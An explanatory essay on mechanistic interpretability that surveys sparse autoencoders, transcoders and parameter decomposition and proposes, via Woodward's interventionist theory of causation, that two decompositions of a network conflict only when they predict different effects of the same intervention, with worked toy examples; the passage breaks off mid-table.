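# Conflicting intervention predictions as the test of whether two decompositions of a neural network are incompatible

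## Decompositions of a network and the interventions that test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the network's inputs, its outputs and the numbers inside it. A language model contains millions or billions of these numbers, too many to understand at once, so researchers begin by breaking the network into parts. A decomposition is an account of a network as a set of parts and their interactions. Different methods produce different decompositions, and two researchers can list different parts for the same model and each have decent evidence for their list.

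One proposed test for whether two decompositions of a neural network contradict each other draws on interventionist theories of causation, which tie causal claims to what would happen if something were changed. Under this test, two decompositions conflict only if they predict different effects of the same change to the same network. The test has no standard formulation, and its ideas are spread across philosophy of science and interpretability research.

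### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then modifies these vectors. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, differ from input to input, whereas its weights are set during training and then stay fixed.

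Each layer adds to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as the vector before it plus two contributions:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry (for instance, setting negative entries to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Because the network adds the outputs of these layers together, it is natural to ask what each part added.

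### Four kinds of part

The oldest decomposition treats each neuron as a part. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector in the middle of the MLP layer. Researchers can identify neurons without having to train or fit anything. But many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, and these neurons explain little.

A sparse autoencoder looks for better parts in the same activations. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

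$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m + b$$

Each part is a feature, also called a "latent" in many papers, which consists of a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $z_i that varies with the input. The autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths, its decoder holds the directions, and $b$ is a constant vector. The list of directions, called the dictionary, usually has many more entries than the decomposed vector has dimensions, but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero on any one input. Some designs do this by penalizing the strengths, while TopK designs keep the $k$ largest and set the rest to zero.

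A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer produced them. A transcoder approximates that computation by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a few active features. Each feature acts as a small rule that adds a particular vector to the output when the input points in a particular direction. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can add to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer, with a separate vector for each. This changes the set of parts quite a lot. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from a report on circuit tracing in which cross-layer features at the first layer replaced a seven-step chain. Researchers also substitute transcoders for the MLP layers in a copy of the network, which is then called a replacement model.

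Parameter decomposition cuts up the weights instead of the activations. The version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

On an input $x$, a single piece contributes $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$, which is $u_c$ scaled by how far $x$ points along $v_c$. A full component may combine pieces from several matrices, and a remainder term makes the total equal the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders' simple functions have a different form from the network's own, which makes them hard to relate to the network's weights and nonlinearities.

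Their method also requires that only a few pieces matter on any given input, so that a researcher can remove the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much. Training tries to enforce this with removals that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. For a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method split about 28 million of the weights into 38,912 pieces, of which roughly 7,000 stayed in use. The condition holds only partly. Shi and colleagues report that 320 steps of adversarial search still find removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that change the output drastically.

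### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test whether a part does what its label suggests by changing it while the network runs and observing the effect. The three standard changes are easiest to understand using a vector small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activation on some input is $(5, 4)$. In the neuron decomposition, the parts have strengths 5 and 4. Suppose a sparse autoencoder for the same layer includes a feature A that points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a feature B that points along $(1, 0)$, and gives them strengths 5 and 2 on this input. Then $5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) + 2 \cdot (1, 0) = (5, 4)$, so both decompositions reconstruct the activation exactly. (The numbers are made up, and real sparse autoencoders leave an error.) Suppose also that a second input gives the activation $(7, 8)$ at the same layer.

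Ablation removes a part's contribution. Patching replaces all or some of an activation with its value from another run. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation.

| Intervention | What happens to $(5, 4)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate neuron 1 | set the first entry to 0 | $(0, 4)$ |
| Ablate feature B | subtract $2 \cdot (1, 0)$ | $(3, 4)$ |
| Ablate feature A | subtract $5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
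| Patch the whole activation | substitute the second run's vector | $(7, 8)$ |
| Patch neuron 1 only | substitute the second run's first entry | $(7, 4)$ |
| Steer along A with strength 10 | add $10 \cdot (0.6, 0.8)$ | $(11, 12)$ |

The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered vector, and the researcher compares the result with the original output. A common variant, mean ablation, sets the part to its average value instead of zero. If neuron 1 averages 1 over ordinary text, mean ablation gives $(1, 4)$.

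In the first two rows, feature B points in exactly the same direction as neuron 1, but ablating the neuron removes 5 while ablating the feature removes only 2, because in the dictionary the other 3 belongs to feature A. An instruction to remove the part that points in this direction is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decomposition.

In parameter decomposition, ablating a piece means subtracting it from the weights. Suppose the next matrix contains a piece with $v = (0.8, -0.6)$. On the activation $(5, 4)$ the piece contributes $(4 - 2.4)\,u = 1.6u$, so removing it changes the matrix's output. Removing it has no effect on the output for $(3, 4)$, where its contribution is zero.

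Real experiments show the same pattern. In work described in a survey by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues ablated a single neuron that responds to French text. The model's prediction error rose by 8% in a network of 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one of 6.9 billion, so a neuron that detects French may still matter little to how a large model handles French. The same survey describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a feature for words that begin with S. That feature is inactive on the word "short", where a separate feature for the word itself is active. Ablating the separate feature cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores that a model gives its candidate outputs), while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The description "words that begin with S" was a good summary of when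 the first feature is active, but a poor guide to which feature carried the spelling of "short".

Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that they can add or subtract to steer a chat model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the direction the model's only representation of refusal. There might be other structures, some of them curved, that do the same job and that researchers haven't found yet.

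### One network, many dictionaries

A list of neurons naturally differs from a list of rank-one weight pieces, because neurons and weight pieces are different kinds of thing. It is more of a problem when the same method gives different lists for the same network and the same data.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. The dictionaries even received the data in the same order. Comparing the results takes some care, because features have no natural order and feature 12 in one dictionary may be feature 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. The measure was cosine similarity: 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at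 right angles. They ran the pairing once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. (Features A and B above, at 0.6, would not count as a match.)

With 131,000 features per dictionary on one MLP layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries from the two seeds shared about 30% of their features. With about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M, they shared 42%. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were interpretable. One, whose nominal partner had a similarity of 0.10, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active.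 Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a universal list of what the model uses.

The degree of instability depends heavily on the set-up. Longer training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it. TopK dictionaries agreed less than the older kind with a penalty on feature strengths, even at equal sparsity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared two dictionaries of 3,072 features trained from different seeds, and 94% of the features in the first had a close match in the second. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, but Paulo and Belrose found that loosening the rule barely changed their own results, so the size and type of the dictionary seem to be a better explanation for the closer agreement.

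Leask and colleagues mainly studied a different variable, dictionary size. They asked whether any size yields canonical units, meaning parts that are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). If one did, larger dictionaries would eventually settle on the same units.

Their first technique, stitching, tests whether a dictionary is complete. They took dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small and moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Sometimes the smaller dictionary then reconstructed the activations better, because the new feature carried information it had missed. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest feature in the dictionary of 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. Sometimes the reconstruction got worse because the same information was now counted twice, and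 the new feature had to replace an existing one instead of being added to the dictionary.

The second technique tests whether features are atomic. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into smaller concepts, including scientists, Germany, famous people and words that start with a capital E. On average, about four of these smaller concepts made up each original feature, and together they accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions.

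Leask and colleagues use a toy example to explain why a larger dictionary would learn compound features. In the example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", which uses two active features. A dictionary with nine can give each combination its own feature, so a blue square needs only one. Training rewards having few active features, so the larger dictionary tends to learn "blue square" even if the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

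The Einstein result is therefore suggestive but incomplete. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE reconstructs the dictionary's own directions and that nobody checked the split against the network's activations or by intervention. The result shows that "Einstein" breaks down neatly in the geometry of the dictionary, but not whether GPT-2 ever handles the pieces separately. The meta-SAE also leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained.

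Some of the variety among decompositions also appears to be superficial. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in seed, and sorted the features by how often each reappeared. They then masked features and fed the reconstruction back into the network. Masking stable features substantially worsened the network's predictions, while masking four times as many of the features that almost never reappeared had little effect. The unstable features also tended to lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of activation space. That subspace recurred across runs, but the choice of axes within it changed.

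Some differences between decompositions are more serious than others. Reordering the features of a dictionary moves every weight to a new place but leaves the function unchanged. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists reordering and rescaling as the exact symmetries of a sparse autoencoder, and nobody would call a reordered dictionary a rival theory. It is harder to judge two dictionaries that use different axes for the same region, or that represent Einstein with one feature in one case and with several features for his attributes in the other. The missing "make sure" feature looks like a real gap, though omitting a feature isn't yet the same as denying that it exists. Circuits, the diagrams of parts and connections that researchers draw for a single behaviour, raise the same difficulty, since more than one can fit. The angles between features can't settle which of these differences are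 disagreements about the network and which are two ways of describing it, because an angle between two features leaves open what the network would do if somebody removed either of them.

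## The criterion and the interventionist argument for it

Asking what a network would do if somebody removed a feature is asking about the effect of an intervention. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward develops an interventionist theory of causation, on which one variable causes another if and only if the second would change under some intervention on the first.

The book's reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* compares this with older theories using the claim that hitting a piano key causes a sound. For Woodward, the claim means that changing the stroke would change the sound. If a gunman had shot the pianist first, there would have been no note, and a harder stroke would have made a louder one. For a regularity theorist, it means only that sounds regularly follow key strokes. For a process theorist, it means that energy travels from the finger to the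 hammer, the string, the air and the ear.

### What counts as an intervention

Some ways of changing a supposed cause are misleading. Air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. If an experimenter sets the needle by hand to match the air pressure, it will still predict storms, even though it doesn't cause them. In a drug trial, swallowing a pill may help patients through the placebo effect even if the drug does nothing.

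Woodward excludes such cases with four conditions, which he lists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. An intervention on a cause $C$ with respect to an effect $E$ must:

1. fix the value of $C$ completely, so that the usual causes of $C$ no longer influence it;
2. not affect $E$ by any route that bypasses $C$ (the pill fails here);
3. not itself result from something that affects $E$ by a route that bypasses $C$ (the needle fails here);
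4. leave the other causes of $E$ as they were, except for any on the path from the intervention through $C$ to $E$.

These conditions are easier to meet in a neural network than in a hospital, because a researcher can overwrite one number and leave the rest of the program alone, but an experiment can still violate them. Suppose a researcher replaces a layer's activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, minus one feature. This also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which may change the output by itself. This is the placebo problem again, and adding the reconstruction error back in solves it. Or suppose the researcher ablates a feature for French on French prompts and compares the outputs with those for untouched English prompts. The language of the prompt now influences both the decision to ablate and the output, so the researcher should instead compare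 each prompt's outputs with and without the ablation.

In a simpler version by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, and an intervention replaces one equation with a constant while leaving the others unchanged. Zero ablation and patching fit this description well, since the new value no longer depends on what the earlier layers computed. Steering is instead closer to what the encyclopedia entry calls a soft intervention, because the result still depends on the earlier layers. The entry's example is an experiment that gives people extra income on top of what they already earn. Soft interventions also provide information about causes, so there is no reason to leave steering out of a comparison.

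### Same observations, different causes

Interventions are useful because two causal accounts can fit exactly the same observations. Woodward's entry shows this with two systems of equations, and the same can happen in a made-up network. Let $p$ be the strength of an early feature, $q$ the strength of a later one, and $z$ the output.

$$\text{Account A:}\quad q = 2p, \qquad z = p + 3q$$

$$\text{Account B:}\quad q = 2p, \qquad z = 7p$$

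When the network runs normally, $q$ equals $2p$, so $p + 3q$ is the same as $7p$. With $p = 1$, both accounts give $q = 2$ and $z = 7$. If a researcher then sets $q$ to 0 and leaves $p$ at 1, account A predicts $z = 1$, while account B still predicts $z = 7$. The ablation distinguishes two accounts that agree on every ordinary run. A chain of features across several layers and a single cross-layer feature that writes directly to the last layer might differ in this way.

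Woodward extends the idea from causes to explanations. A good causal explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law, together with the wire's shape and charge, gives the strength of the field and the strength it would have if somebody twisted the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The wire's colour does not belong in the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

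Few causal claims hold under every intervention. Hooke's law, $F = -kX$, gives the force with which a spring resists being stretched, but it stops holding if someone stretches the spring too far. Woodward calls a generalization invariant over the range of interventions under which it holds. Newton's law of gravitation is invariant over a much wider range than Hooke's law, though it too fails where relativistic effects become important. A generalization needs some range of invariance to count as causal, and with a wider range, we can use it to answer more questions about what would have happened. A claim about a feature may likewise hold when a researcher halves the feature's strength but fail when they multiply it by twenty. Anyone who compares two decompositions therefore has to state which interventions the comparison covers.

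### The definition of conflict

The criterion applies this account to decompositions. Since no standard formulation exists, the version below is a proposal. It has five ingredients:

- $M$, the original model;
- $X$, a set of inputs;
- $I$, an intervention family, which states the changes to make and where to make them;
- $P_D(x, i)$, the intervention prediction of decomposition $D$: the output that $M$ should give on input $x$ under intervention $i$ if $D$ is right;
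- $\varepsilon$, a tolerance.

Let $d$ measure the distance between two predictions, for instance the absolute difference between two logits. Then

$$D_1 \text{ and } D_2 \text{ conflict relative to } (I, X, \varepsilon) \iff d\big(P_{D_1}(x,i),\, P_{D_2}(x,i)\big) > \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } x \in X,\ i \in I$$

The comparison only makes sense if each decomposition yields a prediction about the same change to $M$. This requires a translation rule that expresses the change in each decomposition's terms.

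Each pair of input and intervention has four possible outcomes. In the table, the intervention actually lowers the network's output by 2, and the tolerance is 0.5.

| Outcome | $D_1$ predicts | $D_2$ predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (on a true prediction) | −2.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Conflict | −2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Silence of one side | −2.0 | none | −2.0 |
| Agreement on a false prediction | 0.0 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

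Silence is the hardest of these to recognize, as Woodward's discussion of the two equation systems shows. Woodward first treats the system without an arrow from the middle variable to the last as leaving open whether there is a causal relation between them. A few lines later, he treats the same system as implying that an intervention on the middle variable would not change the last one. Both readings are reasonable, because a missing arrow rules out a causal relation only if the researcher offers the system as a complete list of causes rather than a partial one.

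The same choice arises with the GPT-2 dictionary of 768 features that had no feature for "make sure". If its users hold that the 768 features, plus some unstructured error, are everything that matters at that layer, they should predict that removing a "make sure" direction has no effect beyond its effect on the existing features. A larger dictionary may then conflict with theirs. If they hold only that the 768 features are among the parts that matter, they make no claim about the rest. The criterion can't determine which they mean, but it does force them to choose. A dictionary with no statement of completeness is likely to fare better in a comparison than it should, because its defenders can respond to every unfavorable result by saying they made no claim about it.

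### Conflict, error and tolerance

Two decompositions conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention. A researcher can therefore find a conflict by working out what each decomposition implies, without running the network. Running the network is necessary only to find out which predictions are wrong, by comparing them with its actual behavior.

The two notions are connected, though loosely. If $M_i(x)$ is the output that the network really gives, the triangle inequality yields

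$$d(P_{D_1}, P_{D_2}) \le d(P_{D_1}, M_i(x)) + d(M_i(x), P_{D_2})$$

It follows that when two predictions differ by more than $\varepsilon$, at least one of them misses the true output by more than $\varepsilon/2$ (the derivation is elementary and isn't taken from the literature). Both may be wrong. If one decomposition predicts a change of −4, the other predicts no change and the output actually falls by 2, each prediction is off by 2. Agreement doesn't show that either prediction is right. Two decompositions can agree to three decimal places and both be badly wrong, which is quite likely if they come from the same training method and miss the same things.

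The criterion needs a tolerance because decompositions are approximations, and even two good dictionaries will give slightly different predictions for almost any intervention. With a tolerance of zero, nearly every pair would conflict, so the criterion would be useless. A natural lower limit for the tolerance is the sum of the two decompositions' error bounds. If one predicts outputs to within 0.2 and the other to within 0.3, their predictions can differ by 0.5 while both stay within their bounds, so a smaller tolerance would count ordinary approximation error as disagreement.

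Too large a tolerance hides real differences. In the Gemma example, someone who expected the general feature for words beginning with S to carry the spelling of "short" would have been off by several logits. That prediction is clearly wrong at a tolerance of 1, but at a tolerance of 10 it would count as agreeing with the correct one.

A tolerance also means that two decompositions can conflict with each other even though neither conflicts with a third. Suppose three decompositions predict changes of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the tolerance is 0.5. The middle one conflicts with neither of the others, but those two conflict with each other. Researchers therefore have to check every pair and can't just group together any two decompositions that don't conflict.

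The choice of $I$ matters at least as much. Adding interventions or inputs can create a conflict but can never remove one, so finding no conflict only shows that there is none among the interventions and inputs tested so far. Single ablations are especially likely to miss conflicts. Woodward's entry describes a case from genetics in which one group of genes produces a trait, and a second, normally inactive group takes over if a geneticist disables the first. Knocking out only the first group leaves the trait in place, so those genes appear to do nothing. To find the real structure, the geneticist has to keep the second group inactive while varying the first.

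For a similar case in a network, suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, both have strength 1. One decomposition has the output as $\max(a, b)$, and the other has it as a constant 1. Both predict that the output stays at 1 if the researcher ablates either feature alone. If the researcher ablates both features, the first decomposition predicts 0 and the second still predicts 1, a conflict that a test of single ablations would miss.

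### The argument, premise by premise

The interventionist case for the criterion is short:

1. A researcher who offers a decomposition makes causal claims about the network.
2. The content of a causal claim is what it implies about interventions.
3. So if two decompositions have the same implications for every intervention, their makers don't disagree about causes.

The first premise fits how researchers describe the field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field partly by its aim of producing causal, mechanistic explanations that experiments can falsify. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies Woodward's account to neural networks. It also explains why finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. If somebody throws block letters into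 a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond uses the word.

Some people would reject this premise for a particular decomposition. They might treat a sparse autoencoder as a compressed summary of a layer's activations, without claiming anything about how the network uses them. This position is coherent, and Paulo and Belrose's phrase "pragmatically useful decomposition" leaves room for it, but it isn't a counterexample to the criterion. Without causal claims, the summary implies no intervention predictions that could conflict with those of another decomposition. It also can't support a claim that steering a feature will make a model safer or more honest.

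The premise about content is more contentious. Process theorists reject it because they think a causal claim concerns a physical connection, such as a transfer of energy. They disagree with Woodward about real cases, such as a plant that dies because a gardener fails to water it. Woodward counts the failure as a cause, since watering would have changed the outcome. A simple process theory doesn't, because no energy passed from the gardener to the plant. Some mechanists, including Stuart Glennan, reject the premise because they think mechanisms are more basic than causation and explain what it is. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, grants that one might argue for laws and mechanisms as a better account of what causal claims mean. The survey *Metaphysics of Causation* covers six families of theories, including interventionism, and concludes that none provides a complete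 reductive analysis.

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects that interventionism confuses a causal claim with one way of testing it. Woodward replies that observational data can also confirm causal claims, but that these are still claims about what would happen under an intervention. No one has to be able to carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, and we can use Newtonian theory to work out how the tides would differ if the pull were weaker, though there may be no physical way to change the pull without also affecting the tides by some other route. Woodward (2000) likewise says that explanatory relationships allow manipulation "in principle". This matters less for neural networks than for astronomy, since a researcher can run almost any intervention on a network that can be written down.

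Cartwright also objects that interventionism treats one sign of causation, usefulness for control, as more important than all the others, such as contact between cause and effect. Woodward accepts this description but asks for a realistic case in which relying on the other signs clearly leads to a better judgment. He doesn't think she has supplied one.

The definition of a cause may also be circular, because it relies on the notion of an intervention, which must cause a change in $C$ and must not cause a change in $E$ by another route. Woodward answers that the definition uses facts about other causal relations, but never the one between $C$ and $E$ under investigation. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this convincing for a theory of how to test causal claims, but not for a theory of what they mean. The objection therefore counts against the premise about content,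 which is a thesis about meaning. It is much less of a problem for the criterion as a working test, because researchers can see from the network's code which numbers feed into which, and so can usually check that an edit to an activation meets the four conditions without first settling which features cause what.

Even if both premises hold, the argument does not establish the criterion, for two reasons. First, its conclusion is about every intervention, while any actual test uses a limited set. Two decompositions that agree on a thousand ablations may still make different causal claims, as the backup example shows. Second, its conclusion is only about causal claims. The absence of causal disagreement shows that two decompositions are compatible only if they make no other claims that could conflict.

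It isn't obvious that all disagreement between decompositions is about causal effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation (the direction in activation space, say) from its content (what the direction stands for). Two researchers could agree about every effect of removing a direction and still disagree about whether it represents deception or fiction. A critic can raise this objection while accepting both premises.

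Ayonrinde and Jaburi set another standard that goes beyond matching outputs. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and they argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one true decomposition, and would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their standard is much closer in spirit to the criterion, but it is meant for choosing which decomposition to prefer for a given purpose, and two decompositions can agree in all their predictions while one is far more useful. For example, the network's full list of weights is enough to predict the effect of every intervention perfectly, but Millière and Buckner point out that such a complete mathematical description would be useless for explaining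 what the network does in a specific context.

### One vector in two bases

Two decompositions can identify different causes without conflicting. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and the network's output is $y = 2h_1$. On an input where $h = (1, 1)$, the output is $y = 2$.

The standard description uses the neurons as parts. Neuron 1 causes the output, and neuron 2 is irrelevant. A second researcher turns the axes by 45 degrees and uses two features as parts:

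$$f_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1), \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(-1, 1)$$

The strength of each feature is the length of $h$ along its direction, so $g_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $g_2 = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt 2$. On this input, $g_1 = \sqrt 2$ and $g_2 = 0$. Rewriting $2h_1$ in terms of these strengths gives

$$y = \sqrt 2\, g_1 - \sqrt 2\, g_2$$

According to this description, feature 1 produces the whole output of 2 on this input, and both features matter in general. The rotated and neuron descriptions both predict that $y$ falls by 2 if the researcher removes feature 1 by subtracting $\sqrt 2 f_1 = (1, 1)$ from $h$, even though they sound like different theories. In the rotated description, $g_1$ falls by $\sqrt 2$, so $y$ falls by $\sqrt 2 \cdot \sqrt 2 = 2$. In the neuron description, both neurons fall by 1. The change in neuron 2 has no effect, and the change in neuron 1 lowers $y$ by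 2.

Other interventions give the same agreement. The table shows how each description divides the change in $y$ among its parts.

| Intervention | Change in $h$ | Via neurons 1 and 2 | Via features 1 and 2 | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove feature 1 | (−1, −1) | −2 and 0 | −2 and 0 | −2 |
| Ablate neuron 1 | (−1, 0) | −2 and 0 | −1 and −1 | −2 |
| Ablate neuron 2 | (0, −1) | 0 and 0 | −1 and +1 | 0 |
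| Steer along $f_2$ with strength $\sqrt 2$ | (−1, 1) | −2 and 0 | 0 and −2 | −2 |

The totals must match because each set of strengths determines the other, and the second formula is the first one rewritten. No change to $h$ can therefore produce a conflict, even with a tolerance of zero.

The row for neuron 2 is perhaps the most surprising, because nothing happens in the neuron description while two equal effects cancel in the rotated one. Woodward's entry discusses the same pattern in a system where one variable influences another by two routes that cancel out. He distinguishes a total cause, where intervening on one variable changes the other overall, from a direct cause, where intervening changes it while separate interventions hold all the other variables in the system fixed. Direct causation therefore depends on which variables the system contains. Neuron 2 is not a direct cause when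 neuron 1 is held fixed, and feature 2 is a direct cause when feature 1 is held fixed. These claims don't contradict each other because they involve holding different variables fixed.

Ideally, we would test whether neuron 1 or feature 1 is the real cause of the output by removing feature 1 while holding both neurons fixed. This is impossible because the feature's strength is just a sum of the neurons' values. The same difficulty arises in philosophical debates about mechanisms, where Baumgartner and Casini argue that nobody can intervene independently on a whole and on one of its parts. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes and disputes their argument. The criterion avoids the problem by comparing predictions about the change to $h$ as a whole, which doesn't require changing the feature without changing its neurons.

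A small change to the example turns this harmless difference into a conflict. Suppose the two neurons have equal values on every ordinary input. Feature 2 then always has strength 0, and a researcher who sees it never activate might drop it. The shorter account is $y = \sqrt 2\, g_1$, which is the same as $y = h_1 + h_2$. It fits every ordinary input and still correctly predicts that removing feature 1 lowers the output by 2. But it also predicts that ablating neuron 2 lowers the output by 1, while the neuron description predicts no change. At any tolerance below 1 the two decompositions conflict, and running the network shows that the shorter account is wrong. The researcher could avoid this result by limiting the account to interventions that keep the neurons equal, but it would then make no prediction about ablating either neuron alone.

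## What counts as the same intervention under two decompositions

Both accounts in the last example yielded a prediction about ablating neuron 2 because their feature strengths were exact formulas in the neurons. Learned dictionaries seldom provide such formulas. "Ablate feature 12" is a definite operation only for a particular dictionary. In another dictionary for the same layer, feature 12 points in a different direction, and there may be no feature that points in the original one. To compare predictions, researchers first have to state the intervention in terms that don't depend on either dictionary, then choose a rule for translating it into each dictionary's features. The choice of rule can determine whether the predictions conflict.

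### Three ways to state a common intervention

The most direct way to specify the same intervention for both decompositions is as a change in the original model's activations. If feature 12 has direction $d_{12}$ and strength $z_{12}$ on some input, ablating it turns $h$ into $h' = h - z_{12} d_{12}$. Once a researcher has computed $h'$, anyone can replace $h$ with it without using the dictionary it came from. The strength varies with the input, so the researcher has to supply a vector for each input. This also works for a decomposition of the weights, since each rank-one piece's contribution can be computed from the vector it receives. But the replacement removes exactly what the first dictionary treats as one part, which may overlap with several parts of the second, so a comparison should also include interventions taken from the second.

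Another option is to intervene on parts that come with the architecture: neurons, weight matrices and attention heads (the units within an attention layer, each of which moves information between positions using its own weights). "Set neuron 300 to zero" means the same thing to everybody. But zeroing a polysemantic neuron slightly disturbs many features at once, so two dictionaries that differ sharply over one feature may still give almost the same prediction. Edits to weights raise a different problem. Removing a rank-one piece of a matrix changes the matrix's output, and a researcher can translate that like any other change in activations. But a transcoder that replaces a whole MLP layer has its own weights, which don't change when somebody edits the layer's. The transcoder therefore makes no prediction about such edits unless its makers supply a rule for them.

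Patching in a whole activation from another prompt avoids naming parts, because the two prompts, the layer and the token position fully specify the intervention. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call an intervention input-restricted if its values come from running the network on real inputs, possibly with other such patches in place. Whole-activation patches suit dictionaries well because the copied vector is an ordinary activation of the kind the dictionaries learned from, so their reconstruction errors should be of the usual size. But a patch changes everything that differs between the two prompts. Copying the whole residual stream at every position just makes the model give the other prompt's answer, which tests neither decomposition. Patching only part of an activation is more informative, but it again requires naming the part.

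### One ablation, two dictionaries

A small example shows how much can depend on the translation rule. (It is made up, and the comparison of rules isn't taken from the literature.) Suppose a layer's activation has two entries and the network's output is $y = 3h_1 + h_2$. On ordinary inputs neither entry is negative, and the first is never smaller than the second. Dictionary A has the features

$$A_1 = (1, 0), \qquad A_2 = (0, 1)$$

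and dictionary B has the features

$$B_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1), \qquad B_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, -1)$$

Both encoders measure how far $h$ points along each direction and set negative results to zero, so no feature can have a negative strength. Writing $a_1, a_2$ and $b_1, b_2$ for the strengths, the two accounts of the output are

$$\text{A:}\quad y = 3a_1 + a_2, \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad y = 2\sqrt 2\, b_1 + \sqrt 2\, b_2$$

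Both dictionaries reconstruct every ordinary activation exactly, and both accounts give the right output on all of them. For $h = (1, 1)$, dictionary A has strengths 1 and 1, dictionary B has strengths $\sqrt 2$ and 0, and both accounts give $y = 4$.

Ablating $A_2$ turns the activation into $(1, 0)$. Dictionary B represents this activation exactly, with both strengths equal to $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$, and both accounts predict $y = 3$. But in B the same intervention is not an ablation, because it halves the strength of $B_1$ and raises the strength of $B_2$ from zero.

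Ablating $A_1$ gives $(0, 1)$, which dictionary B cannot represent exactly. Any mixture of $B_1$ and $B_2$ with non-negative strengths has a first entry at least as large as the absolute value of its second, so no such mixture equals $(0, 1)$. The encoder gives $B_1$ a strength of 0.71. The projection onto $B_2$ is $-0.71$, which the encoder sets to zero. The reconstruction is $(0.5, 0.5)$, leaving a remainder of $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

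One rule is to re-encode the new vector and use only the resulting strengths. Dictionary B then predicts $2\sqrt 2 \cdot 0.71 = 2$. Another is to compute the same strengths but keep the remainder as an error term, which the rest of the network receives with the features. The error term contributes $3 \cdot (-0.5) + 0.5 = -1$, so the prediction is 1.

| Translation rule for B | Strengths of $B_1$, $B_2$ | Error term | B's prediction | A's prediction | Actual output |
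|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encode and drop the remainder | 0.71, 0 | none | 2 | 1 | 1 |
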